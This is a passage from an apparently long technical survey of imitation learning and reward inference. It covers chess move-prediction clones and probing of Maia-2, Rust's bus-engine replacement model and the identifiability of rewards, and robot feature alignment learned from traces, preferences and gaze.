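Carlson found that personal vectors reduced cross-entropy by 0.4% for players rated above 2500, but accuracy stayed at 62.8%. A vector can raise the probability of a player's second-favourite move from 20% to 30% without changing which move the model ranks first. Accuracy doesn't measure that change, even though it makes the clone a better estimate of the player's policy. The benefit of personal vectors was larger for weaker players, whose reasonable choices differ more, and was greatest in the opening.

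Sogliuzzo and colleagues also argue that style should be measured by comparing the overall mix of moves, rather than by accuracy. Their method turns each move into a point on a map, divides the map into 225 cells and compares how often the player's and the clone's moves fall in each cell. By this measure, adding a search to the fitted clone brought it closer to the player, reducing the average distance from 0.141 to 0.101, even though accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%.

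That is hard to accept as better imitation. The measure pools all positions, so a clone can score well by making the right kinds of move in the wrong positions, just as a clone of the cyclist could turn left at the right overall rate but at random junctions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search may simply smooth out the distribution. A distance of 0.101 is also no smaller than the distance between the two most similar of the 16 players.

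### Does a clone set to a low rating still recognise a threat?

Maia-2 can play like a beginner or an expert with the same weights, depending on the rating it is given. When it blunders at a low rating, it may not represent the threat on the board, or it may represent the threat and still choose a bad move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens.

The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move from some higher rating onward. They also wrote rules that let a computer check a position for 172 concepts. Most of the concepts concern single squares, such as whether a piece there has more attackers than defenders. Others are tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others.

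The researchers tested whether the network represents a concept by training *probes*, simple classifiers that take the 1,024 numbers the network has computed for a position and predict whether the concept is present. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right about 96% of the time, whether Maia-2 was playing at the lowest rating or the highest. Probes trained at the highest rating were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest, so the network represents the concepts in nearly the same way at both.

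A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network could use it to choose better moves. Jiao and colleagues therefore changed how the network uses the information.

In the first experiment, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into move probabilities. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts with enough data, training the layer to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy at finding that move in new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A layer trained using only the highest rating still reached 80.0% when tested on the lowest. A layer trained on one concept usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so retraining had specialised the layers rather than simply produced a stronger player.

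In the second experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features that tend to be active when a concept is present. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The probes' accuracy changed by less than one point.

So at a low rating Maia-2 seems to keep these concepts but select weaker moves. The network's design makes this less surprising. The part that first processes the board never receives the rating, and the later layers add to its output instead of replacing it. The same weights also have to predict experts' moves, so training favours preserving information that experts use.

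The concepts are simple, and Jiao and colleagues note that their results do not cover planning several moves ahead. In the Maia-2 paper, earlier probes by Tang and colleagues did find a difference for more complicated judgements. Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to recover from the network at higher ratings, while simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, were equally easy to recover at all ratings. Setting a lower rating may therefore worsen the network's evaluation of a position without affecting how well it represents simple facts.

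None of this shows whether beginners recognise the threats they fail to deal with. A beginner who never notices that a knight is under attack may play the same move as one who notices but hopes for a counterattack, and the same clone would predict both. Jiao and colleagues similarly point out that when software simulates a student, a realistic wrong answer does not prove that the simulation has a student's gaps in knowledge. Finding out what beginners notice requires evidence from beginners, such as their answers when asked to point out every piece under attack before they move.

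The original Maia 1100, which learned only from players rated around 1100, might represent fewer of the concepts, but Jiao and colleagues probed only Maia-2.

### A clone that can't see the clock

Jiao and colleagues studied features that a clone has but doesn't act on. A clone can also lack features that people act on, such as the time left on the clock. None of the three Maias receives this as an input, and their training data excludes positions where players had little time left.

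In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two almost identical networks, based on Maia-3's design, on games that included time trouble. One network received the time limit, both players' remaining time and the time spent on the last eight moves, while the other always received zeros for these inputs. The test set had about 1.49 million positions from May 2026.

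| Time left, as a share of the starting time | With clock | Without clock | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The overall gain is small because players make most moves with plenty of time left. The average barely reflects the failure in time trouble, much as average prediction error in driving barely reflects the rare dangerous moments.

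A clone that doesn't have the clock as an input estimates an average policy. If players in a certain position blunder 5% of the time when calm and 15% of the time when rushed, and half of them are rushed, the best estimate without the clock is 10% for everyone, which is too high for the calm players and too low for the rushed ones. The cyclist clone without weather data had the same problem.

Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random from each clone's probabilities and measured how much worse they were than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 on average when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The clone without the clock lost slightly more than people with plenty of time and 14.9 less than people with almost none. The clone with the clock stayed close to people throughout.

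Players in severe time trouble blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the clone with clock inputs blundered on 11.4% in the same positions. When the researchers kept the positions the same but changed the clock inputs to show plenty of time, that clone's blunder rate fell to 9.0%, close to the 9.5% of the clone without clock inputs. The extra mistakes therefore come from the clock inputs, not from the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

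A larger version also beat the published Maia-3 on the same test set, by 1.3 points overall and 4.9 in severe time trouble. Maia-3 had trained on different data, with no games faster than blitz and no time trouble, so the clock might not explain the difference. Dziwniel and Lu checked with a *permutation test*, giving each position the remaining times and recent thinking times from another, randomly chosen position with the same time limit. The clock readings stayed realistic as a group but no longer matched the boards. In severe time trouble, the swap removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points.

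The test confirms that the clone relies on the clock, but 4.3 points probably overstates how much the clock helps, because permuted inputs give the clone false information, which can be worse than none. The 2.45-point difference between the two matched networks is a fairer estimate, since one of them was trained without a clock.

The larger clone led by only 0.4 points on positions chosen by Maia-3's own rules, which exclude moves made in time trouble. Those rushed moves had provided most of the evidence that anything was missing.

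Calculation is another feature that Maia-3 lacks. Searching ahead made the original Maia worse at predicting club players, but Carlson found that it improved predictions for the strongest players. Matilda can receive Stockfish's evaluation of each candidate move. Adding these evaluations to an otherwise identical network reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% above 3000. The benefit was greatest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed for a tactical reason and the player had found the best one. This suggests that elite players calculate in positions where a clone trained to recognise familiar patterns makes mistakes.

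Cheating would produce the same pattern, since people who secretly consult Stockfish also play its moves. In the raw data for ratings above 3000, at least 76% of the positions came from openly automated accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these, but some undetected cheaters may remain. In the board game Go, a search program's evaluations also improved predictions of professional games from 2014 and 2015, when the players had no superhuman Go program to consult.

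## Bus engines: from estimated choices to estimated preferences

The chess clones estimate which moves people choose, but not what people expect to gain from them. Economists have long estimated such gains and losses from records of decisions. A standard teaching example is Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin.

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) asked what costs would explain when Zurcher replaced a bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, but waiting too long leads to breakdowns. Rust knew the price of a replacement, about $9,500 for the newer buses and $7,500 for the older ones. But he had no figures for the cost of routine maintenance or breakdowns, and accounts don't record the cost of inconveniencing passengers. So he tried to infer from Zurcher's decisions how fast Zurcher thought these costs rose as an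 engine aged.

Zurcher gave Rust about ten years of records, with a monthly odometer reading for each bus and a diary of repairs. Rust's main analysis covers 104 buses and 8,156 bus-months, in which Zurcher replaced 60 engines. The action each month is to keep or replace the engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles.

According to the records, engines for the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average.

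A clone of Zurcher is the share of engines he replaced in each mileage band. It can predict his decisions, but engine prices hardly changed during those years, so it contains no evidence of what he would do if the price doubled. We could predict that from an estimate of his costs.

### Shocks and discounting

The 60 engine replacements came at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles, so Zurcher was not simply replacing every engine at the same mileage. Rust assumed that he also acted on things missing from the data, such as a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running well, or a full workshop. The model represents these as random *shocks*, one added each month to the value of keeping the engine and one to the value of replacing it.

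Rust made four main assumptions:

- Zurcher chooses whichever action has the higher total value, counting this month's costs, the shocks and all expected future costs.
- He knows how quickly buses accumulate miles.
- The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that leads to a simple formula. Given the mileage, they are independent from month to month.
- A cost one month ahead counts β times as much as a cost today, where β is the *discount factor*. Rust set β to 0.9999, so Zurcher cares almost as much about next year as about this one.

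Let v_K(x) be the value of keeping an engine with mileage x, and v_R the value of replacing it, both before adding the shocks. Replacement resets the mileage to zero, so v_R is the same at every mileage. With Gumbel shocks, the probability of replacement is

P(x) = exp(v_R) / (exp(v_R) + exp(v_K(x)))

This is the *softmax* rule, under which better options are more probable but no option has a probability of zero.

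### From probabilities to costs

Rust searched for the costs by trial and error. For each set of costs, a computer worked out the best replacement policy and compared it with Zurcher's decisions, so every trial meant solving the whole planning problem again. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993), the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by starting from the decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe their method, which has two steps:

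1. Estimate the probability of each choice in each state. Economists call these *conditional choice probabilities*, and estimating them is behaviour cloning.
2. Use the softmax rule to turn the probabilities into differences in value, and the differences in value into costs.

For the second step, divide the probability of replacing by the probability of keeping and take the log. The denominators cancel, leaving

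log [P(x) / (1 − P(x))] = v_R − v_K(x)

The left side is the *log-odds* of replacement. If Zurcher replaces 2% of engines at some mileage, the log-odds are −3.89, so keeping such an engine is worth 3.89 units more to him than replacing it. The size of a unit depends on the spread of the shocks, which can't be estimated from his decisions alone. Units can be converted to dollars using the known price of an engine.

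These values include future costs, which also have to be estimated before this month's cost can be separated out. The clone supplies them too. Under the Gumbel assumption, the expected value of owning a bus with mileage x, before this month's shocks occur, is v_R − log P(x). If Zurcher would hardly ever replace an engine, it must be worth a lot to him as it is. Substituting this into the log-odds gives

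c(x) = RC + log-odds(x) + β × [L_R − L_K(x)]

- c(x) is the extra monthly running cost at mileage x, compared with a new engine.
- RC is the cost of replacement.
- L_R is the average of log P over the mileages the bus might have next month if Zurcher replaces the engine now.
- L_K(x) is the same average if he keeps it.

At zero mileage, replacing the engine changes nothing except that Zurcher pays for it, so the log-odds there equal −RC.

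Suppose that each month Zurcher replaces a new engine with probability 1 in 10,000 and an engine with 200,000 miles with probability 2%, and that one more month of driving hardly changes either probability. RC is then 9.21 units. If Zurcher ignores the future (β = 0), the running cost at 200,000 miles is 9.21 − 3.89 = 5.32 units a month, or about $5,500 if an engine costs $9,500. With β = 0.9999, the last term subtracts 5.30 units and leaves 0.02, or about $21 a month. The second estimate is much lower because someone who plans ahead will buy a new engine for years of small savings, even if it doesn't pay for itself almost immediately. Both estimates use the same clone, so they differ only because of the assumed discount factor.

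Economists rarely calculate each c(x) separately like this. They usually assume the cost is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as mileage and its square, and choose the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. They use the clone's probabilities once, to work out how each choice affects future features.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that this method needs less computation than Rust's because it values the future using the person's estimated policy, rather than computing the best policy for each new set of costs. The answer is less precise, because errors in the clone carry over into the costs. A later method repeats the procedure, using the fitted costs to improve the probabilities and the new probabilities to refit the costs. If the first clone is close enough to the truth, this converges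 to the answer Rust's method would give.

### How errors in the clone affect the costs

The table shows three possible records of 200 bus-months at a given mileage.

| Replacements | Probability | Log-odds | Standard error of log-odds | Log-odds with one imaginary choice added each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | −1.39 | 0.18 | −1.37 |
| 4 | 2% | −3.89 | 0.51 | −3.67 |
| 0 | 0% | none | none | −5.30 |

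The standard error of the log-odds is approximately √(1/k + 1/(n − k)) for k replacements in n bus-months, so it depends mainly on how many times the person made the rarer choice. The second row estimates Zurcher's behaviour more precisely than the first, since its replacement probability has a standard error of 1 percentage point rather than 2.8. But its log-odds, which are used to estimate his preferences, have a standard error almost three times as large.

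Such errors barely affect a clone's score on held-out data. If the true probability is 2% and the clone predicts 1%, its cross-entropy is only 0.004 above the minimum, but its log-odds are off by 0.70.

Suppose the first row comes from high-mileage engines and the second from lower-mileage ones. If Zurcher ignores the future, their running costs differ by 3.89 − 1.39, or about 2.5 units. The standard error of this difference is 0.54, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.6.

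The errors matter more when he plans ahead, because the cost is then a small difference between large numbers. In the earlier example, a running cost of $21 a month depended on a 2% chance of replacement next month. If that estimate were 2.1%, the running cost would be −$29, as if old engines were cheaper to run than new ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 20,000 bus-months at that one mileage, more than twice the number in Rust's main analysis across all mileages. Assuming a simple formula for the costs avoids the need for so much data at one mileage by combining evidence from every mileage.

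When there are no replacements, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. Adding imaginary choices, as for the cyclist at the market square, makes the estimate finite, but its value depends on how many are added. This matters most for new engines, because their log-odds determine RC. With no replacements in 200 bus-months, adding one imaginary choice each way gives an RC of 5.3 units, adding half a choice gives 6.0, and adding a tenth gives 7.6. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a record of 200 bus-months has a 98% chance of containing no replacements, and adding one choice each way then makes the estimated odds of replacement about 50 times too high.

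Smoothing across neighbouring mileages causes a different bias. If Zurcher replaces 2% of engines in one mileage band and 8% in the next, and the two bands have the same number of bus-months, pooling them gives 5% for both. Smoothing reduces the variation from chance, but it also reduces the real difference between bands, so the estimated running cost rises too slowly with mileage.

Rust had this problem at high mileages, where he had few buses. The replacement rate in a mileage band could be 0% or 100% depending on a single bus, and wider bands helped only somewhat. Assuming a formula for the running cost gave smooth curves, but formulas that fitted the data about equally well gave different curves where data were scarce. A quadratic formula implied that the replacement rate would fall after 350,000 miles, and a cubic one that it would rise sharply after 300,000.

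Rust therefore asked Zurcher which curve best matched his behaviour. Zurcher chose the curves from two other formulas, in which the running cost rises either linearly with mileage or with its square root. Both curves level off at a replacement rate of about 7% or 8% a month. He explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. That is plausible, because mechanics replace individual parts as they fail, so an old engine contains many newer parts. At those mileages, Zurcher's opinion was probably better evidence than the handful of buses, although people can be wrong about their own habits.

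### What Zurcher's decisions implied

These are the results for the straight-line formula, with the estimates converted to dollars using the actual price of a replacement:

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Bus-months | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Replacements | 27 | 33 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Price of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, β = 0.9999 | $3.91 | $1.71 |
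| The same, β = 0 | $126 | $70 |

With β = 0.9999, the running cost rises more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines sooner despite the higher price. The estimate is rough, since the standard error for the newer buses is 37% of the estimated slope before conversion to dollars.

Rust tested whether Zurcher planned ahead by comparing how well β = 0 and β = 0.9999 fit the data. For all 104 buses together, β = 0.9999 fits significantly better (p = 0.0004). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in how the original analysis rounded mileages after a replacement. Correcting it hardly changed the estimates or the test result.

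But the test relies on the straight-line formula. When Rust let the running cost take any value in each mileage band, both values of β fitted equally well, because any replacement rates could come from either a manager who plans ahead and faces slowly rising costs or a short-sighted one who faces steeply rising costs. Rust rules out β = 0 mainly because it implies implausible costs. On the newer buses, an engine at 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one.

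The choice of β also affects predictions. Rust used the model for the 1975 buses to calculate how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different prices. The two versions agree at the price he paid, which is the only price in the data, but the short-sighted version predicts a much larger response to a change in price. Settling which is right would take evidence of how Zurcher responded to a different price, which a better clone would not provide.

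### Why many reward functions fit one policy

Even with β fixed, the decisions don't determine the reward function. With 90 mileage bands and two actions, there are 180 rewards to find, but the clone supplies only 90 probabilities.

Take any function h(x) of the mileage and change every reward to

r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + β × E[h(x′)] − h(x)

where x′ is next month's mileage and E[h(x′)] is the average of h over its possible values. Over time, the h added in one month cancels against the h subtracted in the next. All that remains is −h at the starting mileage, which no decision can change, so the best policy stays the same. Rawat and Rust explain that all the reward functions related in this way fit the person's behaviour equally well.

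Suppose the city charged Zurcher a disposal fee of $10 for every 5,000 miles on each engine he removed. If he gives equal weight to all future months, the fee shouldn't change his decisions or the record of them, because he will pay $10 per 5,000 miles whether he replaces engines early or late.

The fee would matter if the workshop started installing used engines with 100,000 miles on them. Zurcher would then pay for those 100,000 miles again at every replacement, so he would have a reason to replace engines less often. Two reward functions that fit the old data equally well would therefore predict different behaviour.

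A *normalisation* is an extra assumption that picks one reward function from those that fit, usually by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Rust assumes that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine has no extra running cost. That leaves 90 unknowns (RC and 89 running costs) for 90 probabilities.

Rawat and Rust warn that if the normalisation is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and predictions. More data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Watching the person in a second environment can help, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant.

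### The log of the policy as a substitute reward

Some questions don't need a normalisation. The terms in h add the same amount to every policy's total reward, so they cancel when one policy is compared with another. Any reward function that fits the person's behaviour will therefore do for the comparison. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the simplest one:

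r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

This reward fits because exp(log π) is π, and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The value of every state in the softmax model is therefore log 1, or zero. Since future values are all zero, they don't affect the choice, and softmax gives back the original policy.

Suppose the bus company wants to compare replacing every engine at 200,000 miles with replacing every engine at 250,000. At a mileage where Zurcher replaces 2% of engines, the score is log 0.02, or −3.91, for replacing an engine and log 0.98, or −0.02, for keeping it. The analyst simulates each rule and adds up its discounted scores. If the softmax model is right, and β and the way buses accumulate miles stay the same, the difference between the totals equals the difference in cost as Zurcher sees it, excluding the shocks.

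### Correcting for errors in the clone

Logs of small probabilities magnify errors in the clone. Van der Laan and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a correction term. Suppose they want the score for replacing an engine at one particular mileage, ignoring the future. The score is log π, where π is the true probability of replacement. They would estimate it in three steps:

1. Fit a clone to one part of the data. Call its estimate p.
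2. In the rest of the data, find the share q of engines that the person replaced.
3. Use log p + (q/p − 1) as the estimate.

If π is 2% and the clone's estimate is 1.8%, the uncorrected score is −4.02, which is 0.105 below the true value of −3.91. If q is 2%, the correction adds 0.111, which leaves an error of 0.006. The correction cancels the part of the error that is proportional to the clone's mistake, but leaves a part that depends on the square of the mistake. A large mistake therefore still leaves a large error. For example, if the clone's estimate were 1%, the correction would turn an error of −0.69 into one of +0.31.

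The general formula works the same way across many states. It gives more weight to states that the policy under evaluation would visit often, and includes a second correction for errors in predicting future rewards. The remaining error comes mostly from the sample's finite size, which ordinary confidence intervals can describe. The intervals are valid for large samples under these conditions, among others:

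- The softmax model is correct, and the analyst knows the discount factor.
- Every action has a probability above some fixed minimum in every state.
- The analyst fits the clone and calculates the correction on different people, or rotates the data so that each person serves in both roles.
- The clone and the estimates of future values improve fast enough as data accumulate. For the log-probabilities, the error must shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of people or buses.

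In simulations with 10,000 recorded sequences of decisions, the correction reduced the average error in one policy's value from 0.082 to 0.014. Without the correction, this error was larger with 10,000 sequences than with 2,500. For a second policy, re-optimised after a change in the available actions, the correction reduced the size of the average error from 0.064 to 0.009. The 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time for the first policy and 94% for the second, though only 90% for the second with 2,500 sequences.

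Zurcher's records would be a much harder test. They cover only 162 buses, including those outside Rust's main analysis. Zurcher also almost never replaced a nearly new engine, so the correction would divide by a probability close to zero.

Van der Laan and colleagues applied the method to two older sets of survey data. One, which Hotz and Miller had studied, covers 2,104 couples who chose each year between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. The model predicts almost no change in births if sterilisation were unavailable, because most couples who would have chosen it would switch to temporary contraception. With β = 0.9, the estimated change is −0.006 births per couple, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006.

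The other covers 731 illnesses among employed people, who chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Ruling out doctor's visits for the first three days of illness reduces the expected number of visits by about 0.23 per illness.

In both cases, removing an option seems to make people better off, by roughly 0.35 to 0.44 units of value, only because the calculation leaves out the shocks, which stand for people's unrecorded reasons for their choices. In the softmax model, someone who chooses sterilisation despite its low average reward usually had a favourable shock. With the shocks included, removing an option can never make a person in this model better off.

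The illness data also show that the estimated rewards vary much more with β than comparisons between policies do. Van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. On the first day of an illness, their estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 with β = 0.90, 0.46 with β = 0.95 and 0.86 with β = 0.99. The estimated benefit of ruling out early visits stayed between 0.38 and 0.41. The confidence intervals treat β as known, so they don't include uncertainty about it.

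### If people are not softmax maximisers

All these methods assume that the softmax rule describes how much more often people choose better options. Suppose Zurcher would want to replace 3% of engines at a certain mileage but forgets to inspect a third of the buses, so he replaces only 2%. His log-odds fall from −3.48 to −3.89. The fitted model would include the effect of his forgetfulness in his estimated preferences and, if the future is ignored, overestimate the cost of replacement to him by 0.42 units.

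Armstrong and Mindermann make a more general objection in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into actions. Zurcher's record fits someone who wants low costs and plans well. It fits equally well if Zurcher wants high costs but plans so badly that he always does the opposite of what he wants. It also fits someone who wants nothing and replaces engines out of habit.

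A normalisation doesn't solve this problem, because it only chooses between reward functions for a given planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, so observers need assumptions about human rationality that they cannot get from behaviour alone.

Such assumptions are never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model.

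One reply is that much of what looks irrational may reflect information the observer lacks. The shocks in Rust's model stand for things Zurcher knew, and Rust argues that someone with over 20 years' experience and a job to protect had the time and incentive to learn to decide well. The data allow a partial test of this account. If the shocks are independent, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once the mileage is known. Rust found no clear sign that it did for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but strong evidence that it did for the newer ones (p = 0.004). He suspected that the newer buses differed in ways not captured by the model.

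Another reply is to model the mistakes. When a person's goal is obvious, their behaviour can reveal false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, estimated their beliefs about where to serve, and attributed their poor choices to mistaken beliefs. Other researchers have modelled people for whom paying attention takes effort. But Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational. They cite AlphaZero's ability to beat every human at chess as evidence that people are not perfect optimisers.

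Defenders can also point to field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite, in which a model estimated on the control group accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group. This is good evidence that such models can predict behaviour in new circumstances, which a clone of the control group might not do.

Accurate predictions are weaker evidence about what people want than about what they will do. If Zurcher wanted high costs but always did the opposite of what he wanted, he would behave like an ordinary cost-minimiser in every experiment, so no prediction could distinguish the two. Almost nobody would believe this of Zurcher, but the reasons for rejecting it come from general knowledge about people and from what he said about his work, such as his account of how slowly maintenance costs rise.

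## Household robots: comparing the robot's features with the person's

Rust could describe Zurcher's decisions in terms of mileage because both of them read it from the same odometers. But when a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, the person pays attention to the mug's tilt and the laptop on the table, while the robot receives a grid of pixels.

Imitation therefore works only if the clone can recover the person's features, φ_H, from its own, φ_R. Bobu and colleagues point out that inferring a reward function instead of a policy doesn't remove this requirement, because the person's idea of a good result also depends on φ_H.

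### A measure of alignment

Bobu and colleagues propose a score for how well the two sets of features match:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ × dim(φ_R)

- Fᵀφ_R(s) is an attempt to calculate the person's features in situation s as weighted sums of the robot's features. F is the table of weights, which stays the same in every situation.
- The double bars measure how far this attempt is from the person's actual features. The formula squares that error, adds it up over all situations and uses the weights that make the total smallest.
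- dim(φ_R) is the number of features the robot has, and λ is a penalty for each one, which the designer chooses.

The restriction to weighted sums matters because, if any calculation were allowed, a raw camera image would count as perfectly aligned whenever it contained the right information, however hard that information was to extract. The penalty exists because each extra feature gives the clone another chance of causal confusion.

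Suppose the person uses two features. Tilt is 1 if the mug is tilted and −1 if it is level, and nearness is 1 if the mug is close to the laptop and −1 if it isn't. The robot has three features: the tilt, the sum of tilt and nearness, and a lamp that is on (1) or off (−1). Tilt, nearness and the lamp can combine in eight ways, which gives eight scenes. With λ = 0.1, the scores are:

| Robot's features | Error over eight scenes | Penalty | Alignment |
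|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, sum, lamp | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt, sum | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt, lamp | 8 | 0.2 | −8.2 |
| Sum only | 8 | 0.1 | −8.1 |

In the first row, the robot recovers nearness by subtracting the tilt from the sum and gives the lamp a weight of zero. Removing the lamp improves the score slightly. Without the sum, the robot has no information about the laptop, so its best guess for nearness is 0, which is wrong by 1 in every scene.

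The result depends on which scenes are included. If the lamp is on exactly when the mug is near the laptop, as it might be in a set of demonstrations, then tilt and lamp predict both of the person's features perfectly and score −0.2, the same as tilt and sum. The formula avoids this tie only because it adds up errors over all possible situations, including unrecorded ones.

The score also depends on the designer's choices. With λ = 10, a robot with no features would score best. Measuring nearness in millimetres instead of metres would multiply its squared errors by a million, so errors in tilt would hardly count. Changing the units of the robot's features does not change the score, because F adjusts to compensate. But Park and Levine found that such changes can alter how a clone behaves, so two robots with equal scores may act differently.

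The biggest difficulty is that nobody can observe φ_H. Bobu and colleagues could score several methods because their experiments used features researchers had chosen in advance. With a real person, a researcher sees only the clone's φ_R, which may include features the person ignores, as in the driving examples. φ_R is therefore a noisy indication of φ_H, and learning more about φ_H requires other kinds of evidence.

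### Teaching features one at a time

People can also demonstrate a feature instead of a task. In a *feature trace*, a person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to the far side of the table. The feature should fall steadily along the way, so every pair of positions gives a comparison for training a network. A trace with 100 positions gives 4,950 comparisons.

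Bobu and colleagues report that features experts taught this way had about a third of the alignment error of the robot's raw observations. Features taught by novices or in a simulator were noisy, which reduced this advantage, and in some cases their error was about as large as that of the raw observations.

Feature traces require people to know which features they use and to isolate them one at a time. With similarity judgements, a person only has to watch three robot movements and pick the two that are most alike. A network then learns features that place those two close together. Someone may see that two ways of carrying a mug are alike without being able to explain why.

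On robot-arm tasks with four chosen features, features learned from similarity judgements usually aligned better with the chosen ones than raw observations or features learned without human input did. With too few judgements, the network learned the wrong structure and alignment was poor. Both sets of results measure alignment with known features, and neither includes a plain behaviour clone, so they don't show how much better a robot would imitate the person.

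### Learning features from preferences

People can also just say which result they like. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, train a robot's visual features on such preferences. A person ranks three videos of the robot at work. If the order is A, B, C, the method treats A and B as more alike than A and C in the respects the person cares about. It models the probability of this judgement as

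e^(−d(A,B)) / (e^(−d(A,B)) + e^(−d(A,C)))

where d is the distance between two videos, calculated by pairing up their frames and comparing the features of each pair. If d(A,B) = 1 and d(A,C) = 3, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the features to make the person's rankings as probable as possible. The robot then earns reward for producing frames that match a video of good behaviour in these features.

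In one simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a target together instead of one at a time. With 150 video rankings, an arm trained with the new method succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45% of the time. Arms trained on rewards that used standard visual features, or that were learned from the same rankings without the new method, succeeded at most about 10% of the time. But a formula replaced the person, ranking videos by the true reward. The arm also received the exact positions of the objects, so only the reward depended on the learned visual features.

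*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a real robot arm with rankings from a real user, and also tested a plain clone. The researchers trained a clone on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines, and to hold a bag of chips by its edge. The user then ranked 20 sets of videos of the clone. The researchers used the resulting reward to rank another 200 sets automatically, and used those rankings to adjust the clone. The table shows how often the user judged the robot's behaviour good, in 15 trials per task.

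| Training | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Clone + 20 rankings, used to learn visual features | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Clone + 20 rankings, used to learn a reward directly | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Clone + 60 rankings, used to learn a reward directly | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Clone + 100 rankings made by hand | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Differences of 10 or 20 points mean little with 15 trials, but the improvement over the plain clone is large for the cup. The savings matter because 200 rankings for a single task took about a day to collect.

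The comparison is weaker evidence against cloning than it looks. The researchers deliberately collected demonstrations with several styles of grasp and were not trying to clone this particular user, so a clone that sometimes squeezes the middle of the bag may be imitating its demonstrators accurately. A fairer test would give the plain clone some demonstrations by the user, who would presumably hold the bag by its edge every time.

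Preferences are also incomplete evidence about φ_H. They reveal what a person cares about in the result, which may differ from what determines their own actions. Someone might carry a mug around the left side of a chair out of habit, but be equally happy with a robot that goes right. The method would learn to ignore the side, even though a clone of that person should take it into account.

### Training a clone on where people look

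Researchers can record where people look without asking them to explain anything. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) sorts earlier methods that use gaze into three groups. Some use gaze to guide a network's attention, some use it to crop or mask the network's images, and others train the network to predict gaze alongside the action. The paper's own method uses gaze to help a robot select relationships between objects.

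The largest recent experiment of the first kind is by Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*. Twenty people operated a robot while watching its camera feed on a screen fitted with an eye tracker. Each person recorded 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, or 12,000 demonstrations in total. The policy, a large pretrained robot model, divides each image into patches and gives each patch a share of its attention. During training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual cloning loss:

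λ × D_KL(gaze ‖ attention)

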